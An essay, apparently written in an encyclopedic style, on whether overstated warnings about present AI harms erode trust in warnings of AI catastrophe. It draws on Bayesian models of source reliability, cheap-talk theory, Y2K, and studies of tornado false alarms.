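# Whether exaggerated warnings about near-term harms undermine credibility of catastrophic risk warnings

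## The argument and where it comes from

People who warn that a technology could cause a catastrophe often also warn about the damage it does today. If they overstate today's damage and their audience finds out, the audience may give less weight to the graver warning, even when it is sound. For example, a drug education teacher might tell a class that trying cannabis leads to addiction and ruin. Several pupils have tried it, or have siblings who have, and know that this usually does not happen. A year later, the teacher warns the class that a street pill may contain enough fentanyl, a very strong opioid, to kill them. This warning is true, but the pupils may believe it less than they would have if the teacher had been accurate about cannabis. The Shafer Commission, a US federal inquiry into marijuana, raised much the same worry in the early 1970s.

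The same people often warn about both near-term harms and catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, sometimes in the same book. A near-term harm is damage short of catastrophe that people say AI is doing now or will do within a few years, such as biased software, faked videos, or lost jobs. A catastrophic risk is a chance of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction.

### Alexander's review of *Human Compatible*

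Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the catastrophic risk seriously, stated the worry plainly in January 2020 in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. He was reviewing *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of the leading textbook on AI. Alexander admired how normal Russell had made the subject sound. Russell starts with present troubles such as biased algorithms and self-driving cars. He argues that they arise because systems pursue the one easily described quantity that people gave them and miss most of what people want. Then he argues that a superintelligent system would have the same defect, with far worse results. Readers already believed from newspapers that AI was causing harm, which left Russell less to prove.

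Alexander objected to the chapter on misuse, which covers surveillance, drones, deepfakes (convincing faked video), algorithmic bias, job loss and social media. Some of these worried him, but he thought others were inflated. He wrote that deepfakes had been around for a couple of years and had led to nothing worse than teenagers making pornography, and he could not see why a forged video of a president ordering a nuclear strike was more dangerous than a forged memo. He was writing before most of the record on deepfakes existed. He thought the best-known complaints about algorithmic bias came down to the fact that no person or algorithm can satisfy several conflicting definitions of "unbiased" at once. The studies he had read did not show that YouTube's algorithm was radicalising viewers or that automation was destroying jobs.

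Alexander conceded that a careful reader would see that Russell appreciates most of these objections. He did not accuse Russell of getting the facts wrong, but complained that the alarm is so much more prominent than the qualifications that a less careful reader takes away only the alarm. By contrast, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review in Physics Today, called Russell's treatment of contemporary AI ethics "commendable". Whether *Human Compatible* exaggerates is therefore open to dispute, but Alexander's fear depends only on some prominent warnings being exaggerated.

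Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, imagined someone in 2040 asking why anybody should believe AI scientists about superintelligence when they used to panic about deepfakes, much as some people now cite global cooling against climatologists. He thought the AI sceptics, unlike the climate sceptics, might have a point. People who fall for every scare about AI could lose their credibility "before crunch time", when it matters most that others listen.

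He argued that a modest claim about the present can be less defensible than an extreme one about the distant future, though he saw that it looks absurd for people who expect machines to destroy humanity to be embarrassed by people who expect fake videos to fool someone on YouTube. An audience can check only the near-term warnings. For example, the forecast high for San Francisco the next day was 59 degrees Fahrenheit. A prediction of 75 was less defensible than a prediction that runaway warming would boil the planet in a century, because the evidence already ruled out 75.

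Alexander then partly took back the worry, because he doubted that society punishes people for being wrong. He asked whether people had lost status for saying Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction, for denying global warming, or for spending twenty years selling "growth mindset" (the idea that believing you can improve brings success) as a cure for everything. If not, he thought, building on public alarm was probably "a brilliant rhetorical strategy with no downsides", though it still left him with distaste and some nervousness.

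I̶t̶

 is a weak reply as it stands. The list is a row of rhetorical questions, and it measures status, which is a different thing from belief. A commentator can keep a newspaper column while readers quietly stop taking his word on one subject. Most of the people on the list also had a political party or a profession behind them, and a small group of AI researchers may not be able to count on the same indulgence.

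Alexander's worry gives writers a reason to be honest, so that others will trust them. Zack Davis, objecting in the first comment under the Slate Star Codex post, gave a second reason, that other people need accurate information. If writers report the evidence and arguments that actually convinced them, readers can combine these with everything else they know. Davis's example was a claim Alexander had mentioned in passing, that $3,000 given to the right charity saves a life. If the figure is false, it misleads donors into spending a great deal of money, whatever happens to the charity's reputation.

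Davis's objection holds even if nobody ever notices the exaggeration, so it neither depends on the claims about lost credibility nor helps show whether they are true. It also does not clearly count against Russell. Alexander ended his review by wondering whether Russell had simply described how he himself came to worry. If so, the present-day examples are the arguments that convinced Russell.

### Five links

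For an overstated warning about deepfakes to make people ignore a warning about extinction, five things have to happen in order.

1. Someone exaggerates: they state a near-term harm as larger, likelier or sooner than the evidence available at the time supported. If the warning was fair when they gave it, the chain never starts.
2. The audience finds out. This fails when the harm is hard to check, when the correction reaches fewer people than the warning did, or when people forget who said what. The pupils could check the claim about cannabis against their own lives. A newspaper reader has no such way to check whether an algorithm radicalised strangers.
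3. The audience trusts the source less. Source credibility is how far an audience takes a speaker to be both competent and honest on the matter in hand. It may survive a mistake if people excuse the error, or share the speaker's politics, or think that the warning itself averted the harm. And an audience that never trusted the speaker has no trust to withdraw.
4. The distrust spreads to other claims by the same source, or to other sources that the audience groups with it. This is spillover. It fails if people judge claim by claim, or see that a campaigner against biased hiring software and a computer scientist worried about loss of control are different people with different evidence.
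5. The audience discounts the catastrophic warning. It need not do so if it has other grounds for belief, such as independent experts, visible accidents or an argument it can follow unaided.

The argument is fragile because all five steps must hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the steps are unlikely to be independent, since an audience hostile to a speaker will be quicker to spot an error, resent it and generalise from it.

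The first link can depend on timing alone. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI released only part of its text-generating model GPT-2, citing possible misuses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. Jack Clark, who worked there at the time, judged five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every misuse on the list had come about, but mostly with much better systems that arrived far later, and with less serious effects so far than he and his colleagues had expected.

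Jones (2026) makes the whole inference in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign site Pull the Plug. He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and to a colleague's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of that within about ten years. Jones answers that the industry said years ago that AI would take people's jobs, and that this has not happened. He also cites Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to eradicate spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars. Coxon made neither of these promises, so Jones is extending distrust of billionaires' failed optimism to the pessimism of a 28-year-old who had just quit his job. Ball (2026) argues similarly in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong,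 so working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

Jones and Ball show that people can treat failed predictions as a reason to doubt warnings of extinction. This doesn't establish that the failures caused anyone's disbelief, because a writer who had always thought extinction absurd would cite the same predictions.

### Lies, exaggerations and honest warnings

In the fable, the boy who cried wolf was lying. Katja Grace observes on her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, that people now say "crying wolf" of anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine, with little suggestion of deceit. The phrase therefore covers three different acts. A liar does not believe the warning. Someone who exaggerates goes beyond the evidence but may believe every word. An honest forecaster correctly gives an unlikely event a small probability, and the event usually doesn't happen.

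Grace's arithmetic shows how often that last case should occur. Suppose that losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as turning out for a wolf that never comes. If *p* is the chance of an attack, *L* the loss and *c* the burden of responding, a warning is worthwhile whenever *pL* is greater than *c*, which here means whenever *p* is above 1 in 100. At that threshold, a boy with perfect judgement raises about ninety-nine false alarms for every real wolf. A warning can therefore be justified even if the event does not happen. But Grace admits that anyone can use this defence, however many alarms they raise and whatever the alarms are about. She wants people to keep detailed records of predictions and score them.

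Villagers without such records hear a shout and see no wolf in all three cases, so they can easily mistake one for another. The public argument about AI in autumn 2026 is partly about which of the three is happening. Some commentators call the companies' extinction warnings a plot to lift share prices or win favourable regulation. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was debating the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence ten months before he started OpenAI. This is good evidence that the warnings are not lies, but little evidence about whether they are accurate. In Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the possibility,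 which both camps neglect, that the warnings are sincere but wrong.

### Other reasons to disregard a warning

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can double as advertising for AI's power. A reader who accepts this would distrust the speaker's motives even if every earlier warning had been accurate.

Fatigue makes people respond less to warnings without making them believe the warnings less. One reader, replying to Grace at World Spirit Sock Puppet, guessed that people hate mistaken alarms because alarms go off all the time and drive them crazy. Someone in that state may agree that a warning is probably true and still not act on it. The usual term, "cry-wolf effect", doesn't separate the two problems, because it covers people believing later warnings less as well as responding to them less.

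Reactance is when people do the opposite of what they are told because they resent being told. Clark suspects that OpenAI provoked it with GPT-2. The company broke with the field's norms by withholding the model, and other groups built and released comparable ones. He thinks there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong". Many of those who made copies presumably also disbelieved the warning, but an accurate warning delivered the same way could have annoyed them just as much.

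The distraction hypothesis runs in the other direction, holding that attention to catastrophic risk draws concern away from present harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that it is more constructive to highlight real challenges than to steer public discussion towards hypothetical ones. Distraction does not require distrust. If anything, people who fully believe the extinction warning are the most likely to forget about biased software. Critics often mix the complaints about distraction and distrust, as Jones does when he suggests that people may see talk of existential risk as a mask for everyday harms.

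A false report of a present harm can also weaken the evidence for a catastrophic warning. Russell uses present failures as evidence that machines given the wrong goal do damage. If one of those failures turns out not to have happened, his argument has less support, and even a reader who trusts him completely should be a little less confident in it.

Finally, people ignore catastrophic warnings that nobody has discredited. Normal Tech cites a 2019 report, convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, that warned of a respiratory pathogen killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009, and governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor blame voters, who reward disaster relief but not preparation.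 They find a similar gap with AI. Many people express concern when pollsters ask about it, but only about half a per cent of Gallup's respondents name it or computer technology as the most important issue. Inaction on AI risk is therefore poor evidence that anyone has stopped believing the warnings. A better test would give one audience an exaggerated near-term warning followed by a correction, give another an accurate warning from the same source, and compare how far each believes a later catastrophic warning.

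## How a failed warning should change trust in the person who gave it

A failed warning is a reason to trust the speaker less, but reliable speakers also get things wrong. How far trust should fall depends on how much more often an unreliable speaker's warnings fail than a reliable speaker's. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the drop, which can then be compared with how real audiences react.

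### Judging the claim and the speaker together

When a listener hears an unlikely claim from someone she mostly trusts, she should think the claim more probable than before. She should also think the speaker somewhat less reliable, because unreliable people make unlikely claims more often.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann put this into a model in 2003. In their model a source is either reliable, and reports the truth, or unreliable, and might as well be tossing a coin. Let *r* be the listener's initial probability that the source is reliable, and *h* her initial probability that the claim is true. Once the source asserts the claim, her new probability that the source is reliable is

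*rh* / (*rh* + ½(1 − *r*))

The numerator is the chance of hearing the claim from a reliable source, and the denominator is the chance of hearing it at all. The result is lower than *r* whenever *h* is below one half. If she was 80% sure the source was reliable and gave the claim a 10% chance of being true, her trust in the source falls to 44% while her belief in the claim rises to 50%.

A later model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, lets reliability vary continuously and allows for sources that are usually wrong. When such a source makes a claim, the listener should believe the claim less than she did before. Car buyers may reason this way about a dealer who insists that one used car is better than another.

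Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise their beliefs about both a claim and its source. In one experiment, 131 people, mostly from mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10, then read a claim by that source and rated it again. One source, Michael, was described to some participants as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict. He recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. On average, unexpected claims, like the one about valium, lowered the source's rating by 1.12 points, while expected claims raised it by 0.45.

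The drop was much less clear when they repeated the experiment with 79 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs. Unexpected claims lowered the rating by only 0.2, and the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, so there may have been no effect. Expected claims again raised the rating by about half a point.

Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a speaker who gives two warnings in turn. The 416 participants read two claims by the same person and rated only the second. Michael first recommends either valium or plenty to drink, and later says that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. Although nobody asked about Michael's reliability, participants who had read an unexpected first claim found the second 0.64 points less convincing, on the same scale of 0 to 10, than those who had read an expected one.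 They also rated it 0.56 points lower than a group who saw no first claim, but Collins and colleagues treated that comparison as inconclusive under their strict test. Compared with no first claim, an expected one made almost no difference (0.09 points).

These effects are modest, and they concern invented people described in a sentence or two. The first claims were also only surprising, not shown to be false, and a proven error might well reduce trust in a speaker more. But the direction of the effects is consistent with the models, and in a separate experiment Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their view of a source's reliability.

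A speaker can lose trust by making a true claim that listeners find surprising. Someone who finds human extinction by AI absurd has grounds to place less trust in anyone who predicts it, even if that person's warnings about deepfakes and job losses have all been accurate. Anyone who wants to blame disbelief on earlier exaggeration has to separate the effect of exaggeration from this one.

### A worked example

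Suppose a listener is 80% sure that an AI researcher is reliable, and thinks that otherwise he is an alarmist. She believes that a reliable warner's near-term predictions come true 70% of the time and an alarmist's 20%. The researcher predicts that deepfakes will decide the next election and that half the country's call centres will close within two years. Neither happens. The two ways in which she could have seen this are:

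- he is reliable and failed twice: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072
- he is an alarmist and failed twice: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128

Her trust is now 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.128), or 36%. After the first failure alone it was 60%.

The researcher then warns of a catastrophe to which she had given a 5% chance. She thinks that a reliable warner would warn of it with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't. An alarmist would warn with probability 0.9 either way, so his warning carries no information. Had her trust stayed at 80%, the chance of hearing a warning about an unreal danger would have been 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and her belief in the catastrophe would have become

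(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.26) ≈ 15%

With trust at 36%, the 0.26 becomes 0.612, and the warning raises her belief from 5% to only about 7%. The two failures removed most of the increase the warning would otherwise have produced.

This assumes that she carries all her distrust over to the new subject. She may think that someone can be bad at forecasting elections but still reliable on the control of advanced machines. If half the loss of trust carries over, her trust in him on the catastrophe is 58% and her belief in it reaches about 10%. If none carries over, her belief reaches 15%. The result therefore depends a good deal on how far distrust spreads in practice, which researchers have measured separately.

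Her initial trust in him matters just as much. The table repeats the calculation for other initial levels of trust, assuming all the distrust carries over.

| Trust at the start | Trust after two failures | Belief in the catastrophe if he had not failed | Belief after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73% | 25% | 13% |
| 80% | 36% | 15% | 7% |
| 50% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| 20% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

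The failed warnings do the most damage among listeners who trusted the speaker. A listener who began with 20% trust in him would have given his warnings little weight anyway. All four listeners started with the same 5% estimate for the catastrophe, and their estimates diverge only because they trust him to different degrees. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter explore this mechanism in a Bayesian model and find that people can polarise on shared evidence even when their prior views about the claim do not bias how they read it.

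The catastrophic warning also lowers trust in the researcher, as the models of Bovens and Hartmann and of Olsson and Angere suggest it would. A reliable warner would give this warning only 14% of the time (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), while an alarmist would give it 90% of the time. Hearing it therefore lowers a listener's confidence that the researcher is reliable from 80% to about 38%, even if the researcher has never been wrong before. The two failed predictions caused only a slightly larger drop.

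All these inputs are invented, and changing some of them changes the results. If an alarmist's near-term predictions came true half the time instead of a fifth of the time, two failures would cut trust only to 59%, and the catastrophic warning would still raise belief to 10%. The calculation also treats the failures as independent. If both predictions failed because AI products spread more slowly than expected, the failures are closer to one mistake than two, and trust should fall less.

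A failed prediction also doesn't prove that the warner exaggerated, since the reliable warner in the example is wrong 30% of the time without exaggerating. A listener can therefore learn more about a warner by examining the evidence behind the warning than by only waiting to see what happens.

A fall in the listener's estimated probability of catastrophe from 15% to 7% doesn't always change what they should do. If the catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as the precaution, Katja Grace's threshold for acting is 1%, and 7% is well above it. The lost trust changes the decision only when the catastrophe is between 6.5 and 14 times as bad as the precaution. Cheap safety testing would still be worth doing despite the researcher's mistakes, but a very expensive measure, such as halting a whole industry, might not be.

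### Warnings that state a probability

Someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen nine times out of ten. Suppose that the events to which a reliable speaker gives 10% do happen 10% of the time, while those to which an alarmist gives 10% happen 2% of the time. After one non-event, a listener who began at 80% should have trust of

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 79%

The non-event hardly changes trust because it would nearly always follow a warning from either kind of speaker. About 23 non-events in a row would lower trust to 36%, the level reached after two failures in the earlier example. If the event happened once, trust would rise from 80% to 95%.

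*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns this into a story. The boy hears rustling and shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he shouts the same thing, and only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. If the boy's 5% was accurate, there was a 90% chance that no wolf would appear on either of the first two days (0.95² ≈ 0.90), so the villagers had learned almost nothing about how reliable he was.

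The post applies the moral to pandemics, arguing that people who raised the alarm over SARS and H1N1 were not wrong to do so. H1N1 is a slightly careless example, since the virus did cause a pandemic in 2009, though a milder one than many had feared. The post also notes that the media tend to leave out the probabilities, so the public hears that something terrible will definitely happen soon. A listener who hears "there is a wolf" and sees no wolf has good reason to count the warning as a failure, even though the boy said something else.

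One reader of the post pointed out that the boy's words could mean two things. He might announce each day that a wolf has a 5% chance of coming that evening, in which case villagers who rush out have misunderstood him. Or he might raise the alarm whenever he thinks it at least 5% likely that a wolf is already in the village, in which case people would understandably stop getting up, just as they ignore car alarms. The reader added that neither case fits existential risk well, because many people estimate that risk and their estimates range from negligible to almost certain.

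A few failed warnings are weak evidence against a speaker who gave low probabilities, even if those probabilities were too high. A speaker who gives a 10% chance to events that happen 2% of the time is overstating the danger fivefold, but listeners would need dozens of cases to be confident of that. They might eventually see that many cases for near-term harms, but they never will for extinction.

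### When precautions may have worked

Y2K is an example of a warning that people acted on. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, and in the 1990s programmers warned that these would mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people predicted failures in banking, electricity supply and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent enormous sums finding and repairing the faults. Very little went badly wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the warning had been a false alarm.

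Suppose the listener who is 80% sure that a warner is reliable also believes that repairs prevent nine out of ten of the predicted harms. Without repairs, as before, the harms would happen 70% of the time after a reliable warning and 20% of the time after an alarmist's. With repairs, they happen only 7% and 2% of the time, so an uneventful new year should lower her trust only from 80% to about 79%. Her neighbour, who starts with the same trust but believes that the repairs did nothing, should go down to 60%. Their disagreement about the programmers comes entirely from what they think the repairs achieved.

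An alarmist can use the same excuse. Anyone whose prediction has failed can say that the warning prevented the harm, and a listener who always accepts this will never recognise an exaggerated warning. She needs evidence about the precautions themselves. With Y2K, the people doing the repairs found plenty of real faults. Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy, which prepared less and still had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed. Both sides may be partly right, since the warnings about faulty dates could have been accurate and the predictions of social collapse exaggerated. A listener should therefore judge the people who gave the warnings separately from those who predicted collapse.

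OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is harder to defend in this way. Since other groups built comparable models anyway, the company's caution can't have prevented much of the misuse it predicted.

### When listeners expect exaggeration

People who give warnings usually want something to happen as a result, and their listeners know it. The discussion so far has left this out and treated the alarmist as someone with a fixed bad habit, but economists have studied how it affects communication.

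*Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) describes the basic setting, in which a sender knows a fact *t*, a number between 0 and 1, that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action. How well each does depends on the fact and the action but not on the message, so lying carries no penalty in itself.

Let *t* be how serious a risk is, with every value equally likely. The public wants its level of precaution to equal *t*, while a campaigner wants it to equal *t* + 0.1. Each side dislikes too much precaution as much as too little. If the public believed her reports, she would add 0.1 to each one. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, she would add a little more, and her exact figures would soon be meaningless.

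The public can still believe the campaigner if she uses only two, vaguer messages, "minor" for risks below 0.3 and "serious" for risks above it. The public then takes precaution equal to the average risk in each range, which is 0.15 for "minor" and 0.65 for "serious". When the risk is exactly 0.3, the campaigner would like precaution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. She prefers the response to "minor" below 0.3 and the response to "serious" above it, so she has no reason to lie. With more than two messages, a bias of 0.1 would give her a reason to lie about some risks. With a bias of 0.25 or more, she would have a reason to lie even with two messages, so the public learns nothing from her.

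This hurts honest people who have something exceptional to report. A campaigner who has found a risk of 0.95 gets the same response as one who has found a risk of 0.35. Stronger words wouldn't help her, because everybody else would start using them too. In the earlier example, the listener would have raised her estimate from 5% to 32% on hearing the researcher's catastrophic warning if she had been certain he was reliable. Because she thought there was a one-in-five chance that he was an alarmist, she raised it only to 15%, even before he had got anything wrong.

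Listeners who hear from the same speaker repeatedly can judge the speaker's record. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they do not know. A speaker becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so speakers have a reason to be accurate now in order to have influence later. But in some situations a speaker gains more by using that reputation to deceive. Someone who wanted the public to believe a false warning about extinction would give accurate warnings about deepfakes for years beforehand. A good record on near-term harms is therefore weaker evidence for a catastrophic warning if the speaker has a great deal to gain from that one warning.

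Exaggerating near-term harms is also a poor strategy for anyone who mainly wants to be believed about catastrophe. Someone who does it may care more about getting attention now, may not expect anyone to notice, or may sincerely believe his claims. If a listener concludes that he judges evidence carelessly, she should still discount his warnings about extinction, but she has less reason to suspect a deliberate plan to mislead her.

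Sobel mentions that a message is no longer cheap talk if it is costly to send or the receiver can verify it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was costly in a way that a blog post isn't, so it is better evidence that he was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

### How real listeners differ from the model

People discount what they hear from sources they distrust. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Across four topics, the net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The students learned roughly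 as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, so distrust had not stopped them from reading the articles.

Hovland and Weiss found that, over time, the students separated the content from its source and came to accept material they had at first discounted. They may still have remembered who wrote it but stopped connecting the writer with what they had read. If that also happens with warnings, a discredited speaker's catastrophic warning may regain some of its force after a few weeks, and so may his exaggerations about the present. The worked example leaves out this effect because its listener always weighs a claim by who made it.

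People may react more strongly than that example allows. In it, an alarmist's warning carries no information, so at worst it leaves the listener at her original 5%. Collins and colleagues found that unreliable sources could lower people's belief in a claim. Participants rated a claim, learned that someone like Michael the drug addict was making it, and then rated it 0.72 points lower in one experiment and 1.73 points lower in another. This fits Olsson and Angere's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. If people came to regard a discredited warner in the same way, his warning about extinction would leave them less worried than if he had said nothing. However, the experiments used sources who sounded unreliable from the start, not respected people who had made mistakes.

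Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, made the best-known claim about real trust, that it takes a long time to build and a single mistake can destroy it. He and his colleagues showed people 45 statements about how a nuclear power plant was run and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the managers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reanalysed the data and reported that, on a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 and good news raised it by an average of 3.07.

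Bayes' rule allows some asymmetry. In the worked example, one failure lowers a listener's trust from 80% to 60%, while one success would have raised it only to 93%, because trust that is already high has little room to rise. But a listener who starts at 20% would gain 27 points from a success and lose only 11 from a failure, and many people were already suspicious of nuclear power. A likelier explanation is that some of the bad news was more revealing. Operators of well-run and badly run plants can both claim to keep good records, whereas falsified records are strong evidence of bad management. If so, people were right to react more to the bad news, and the size of the asymmetry depends on which statements the researchers chose.

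Later studies have also found the asymmetry, but not in every case. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that negative events had the greater effect on trust. Two surveys by Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, suggest that existing trust affects how people respond to news. As Eiser and White describe the results for nuclear power, good news had more effect on people who already trusted the managers, while distrustful people found bad news more informative. Eiser and White also described the same kinds of event to participants, set in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news did for pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed less negatively.

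This means a warner with loyal followers may lose less trust after a few failures than the model predicts, since the followers will find excuses. Hostile listeners will seize on the same failures, but according to the earlier table they had little trust to lose. Slovic's claim therefore seems too general. It holds best where people already think badly of the institution.

The work on asymmetry is mostly about people who manage hazards, and their failures to prevent harm, such as nuclear accidents, are a different kind of error from a failed warning. Eiser and White asked how trust in a plant's managers would change after correct and incorrect judgements that the managers either disclosed or hid. In one case, the managers shut the plant down and warned local residents, but the alarm system turned out to be faulty. This openly admitted false alarm raised trust more than a correct warning did.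 Trust fell sharply only when managers missed a real danger and concealed it.

This is good news for cautious people who are honest about their mistakes. It is less reassuring about exaggerated warnings, because the managers in the story reported a real signal straight away and had no obvious reason to inflate it, whereas a campaigner or a company might. Eiser and White also tested only single events, and expected people to be less forgiving of several false alarms in a row.

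## What repeated false alarms do to people's responses

Weather warnings are a simple way to test whether people stop listening to a source that keeps being wrong, because one agency warns the same public about the same danger many times and records how often nothing happened. If people tolerate dozens of failed tornado warnings, two failed predictions about deepfakes seem less likely to discredit a warning about extinction.

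The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that aren't followed by the event, including warnings the forecaster had good reason to issue. If a county receives eight tornado warnings and a tornado follows two of them, its ratio is 75%, which is about the average for the United States.

### Cancelled shocks and broken sirens

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, studied false alarms in laboratory experiments and published the results in *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). He threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy.

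A volunteer threatened with a shock in an experiment can judge the warning by little except whether the shock comes, but people at home can check a warning by looking out of the window, turning on the television or ringing a neighbour. In January 2018, a Hawaii state agency mistakenly sent phones an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to withdraw it. Neighbours conferred in their driveways, and some people noticed that they could hear no air-raid sirens. In a later survey, at least one man said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time.

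Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, had eight false alarms in four years. In July 2020 a crew working on the dam's siren set it off by accident, and a loudspeaker told residents that the dam had failed. Cars soon filled the roads. Collienne Becker, who tried to flee, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. The mayor said that when the siren sounds, he drives up to the evacuation site and nobody else comes. But the director of the town's senior centre said the false alarms had left her organisation better prepared.

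In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie distinguishes one false alarm from many and says that people usually keep responding if they understand why an alarm was false. The people of Carnation learned the cause of the first alarm within the hour, but some stopped responding anyway. A good explanation may help people keep trusting a forecaster who misjudged a storm, but it helps less when a siren keeps breaking.

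### Tornado warnings and deaths

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested for the cry-wolf effect using records of deaths and injuries. If false alarms teach people not to take shelter, tornadoes should do more harm where the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, has been high. They compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between places, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

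Sutter and Simmons explained the method more fully a year later in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (2010). For each of almost 21,000 tornadoes, they calculated the share of warnings in the same state over the previous twelve months that had been false. They then estimated how casualties varied with that share, controlling for the tornado's strength, the time of day, the length of the warning, the number of mobile homes and other features of the county. The estimates were smaller than their earlier ones. An increase of one standard deviation (11.7 percentage points) in the share of false alarms was associated with 10% more deaths and 9% more injuries.

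Adding 11.7 points to the 2004 national false alarm ratio of 74% would lower the share of warnings followed by a tornado from about 26% to 14%. A 10% rise in deaths is small for such a large loss of accuracy. By comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in a county's mobile homes was associated with 36% more deaths.

There is some reason to doubt even the 10%, because only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone and 41 of those accounted for half of all the deaths, so a few storms can change the estimates a lot. The same analysis implied that a warning given 16 to 20 minutes ahead led to 57% more deaths than no warning at all. Sutter and Simmons thought this was probably an anomaly caused by a few very deadly tornadoes that forecasters had warned of well in advance. One of these killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, in 1987 after a 22-minute warning. Residents had been watching Spanish-language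 channels that didn't broadcast it. The estimate for injuries is more reliable, since nearly 2,000 tornadoes injured someone, and it is in the same direction.

Casualty records also do not show how people responded to the warnings. Simmons and Sutter infer from the higher casualties in places with many false alarms that people there ignored the warnings. But storms in those places might instead be hard to read on radar and hard to see coming, which would make the forecasts worse and the tornadoes deadlier without any loss of trust.

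### What residents believe and what they do

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 to ask whether people had taken shelter. They usually called within a few weeks, so that people would still remember, and completed 804 interviews. They calculated each county's official false-alarm ratio over about three years, and also asked residents how frequent false alarms were in their area, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10.

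Nearly two thirds of residents answered 1 or 2, although the official ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between people, the official ratio did not predict the answers, but trust in local weather providers did. People with more trust thought false alarms were rarer. Accurate forecasts may have led them to trust the providers, or people may forget the mistakes of forecasters they like.

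Residents were less likely to act in counties with higher official false-alarm ratios, even though they seemed not to know the ratio. For each rise of ten percentage points in a county's ratio, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Residents' beliefs about how often false alarms occurred made no detectable difference. Trainor and colleagues called their result for the official ratio the first direct quantitative evidence of a link with protective behaviour, and urged significant caution in interpreting it.

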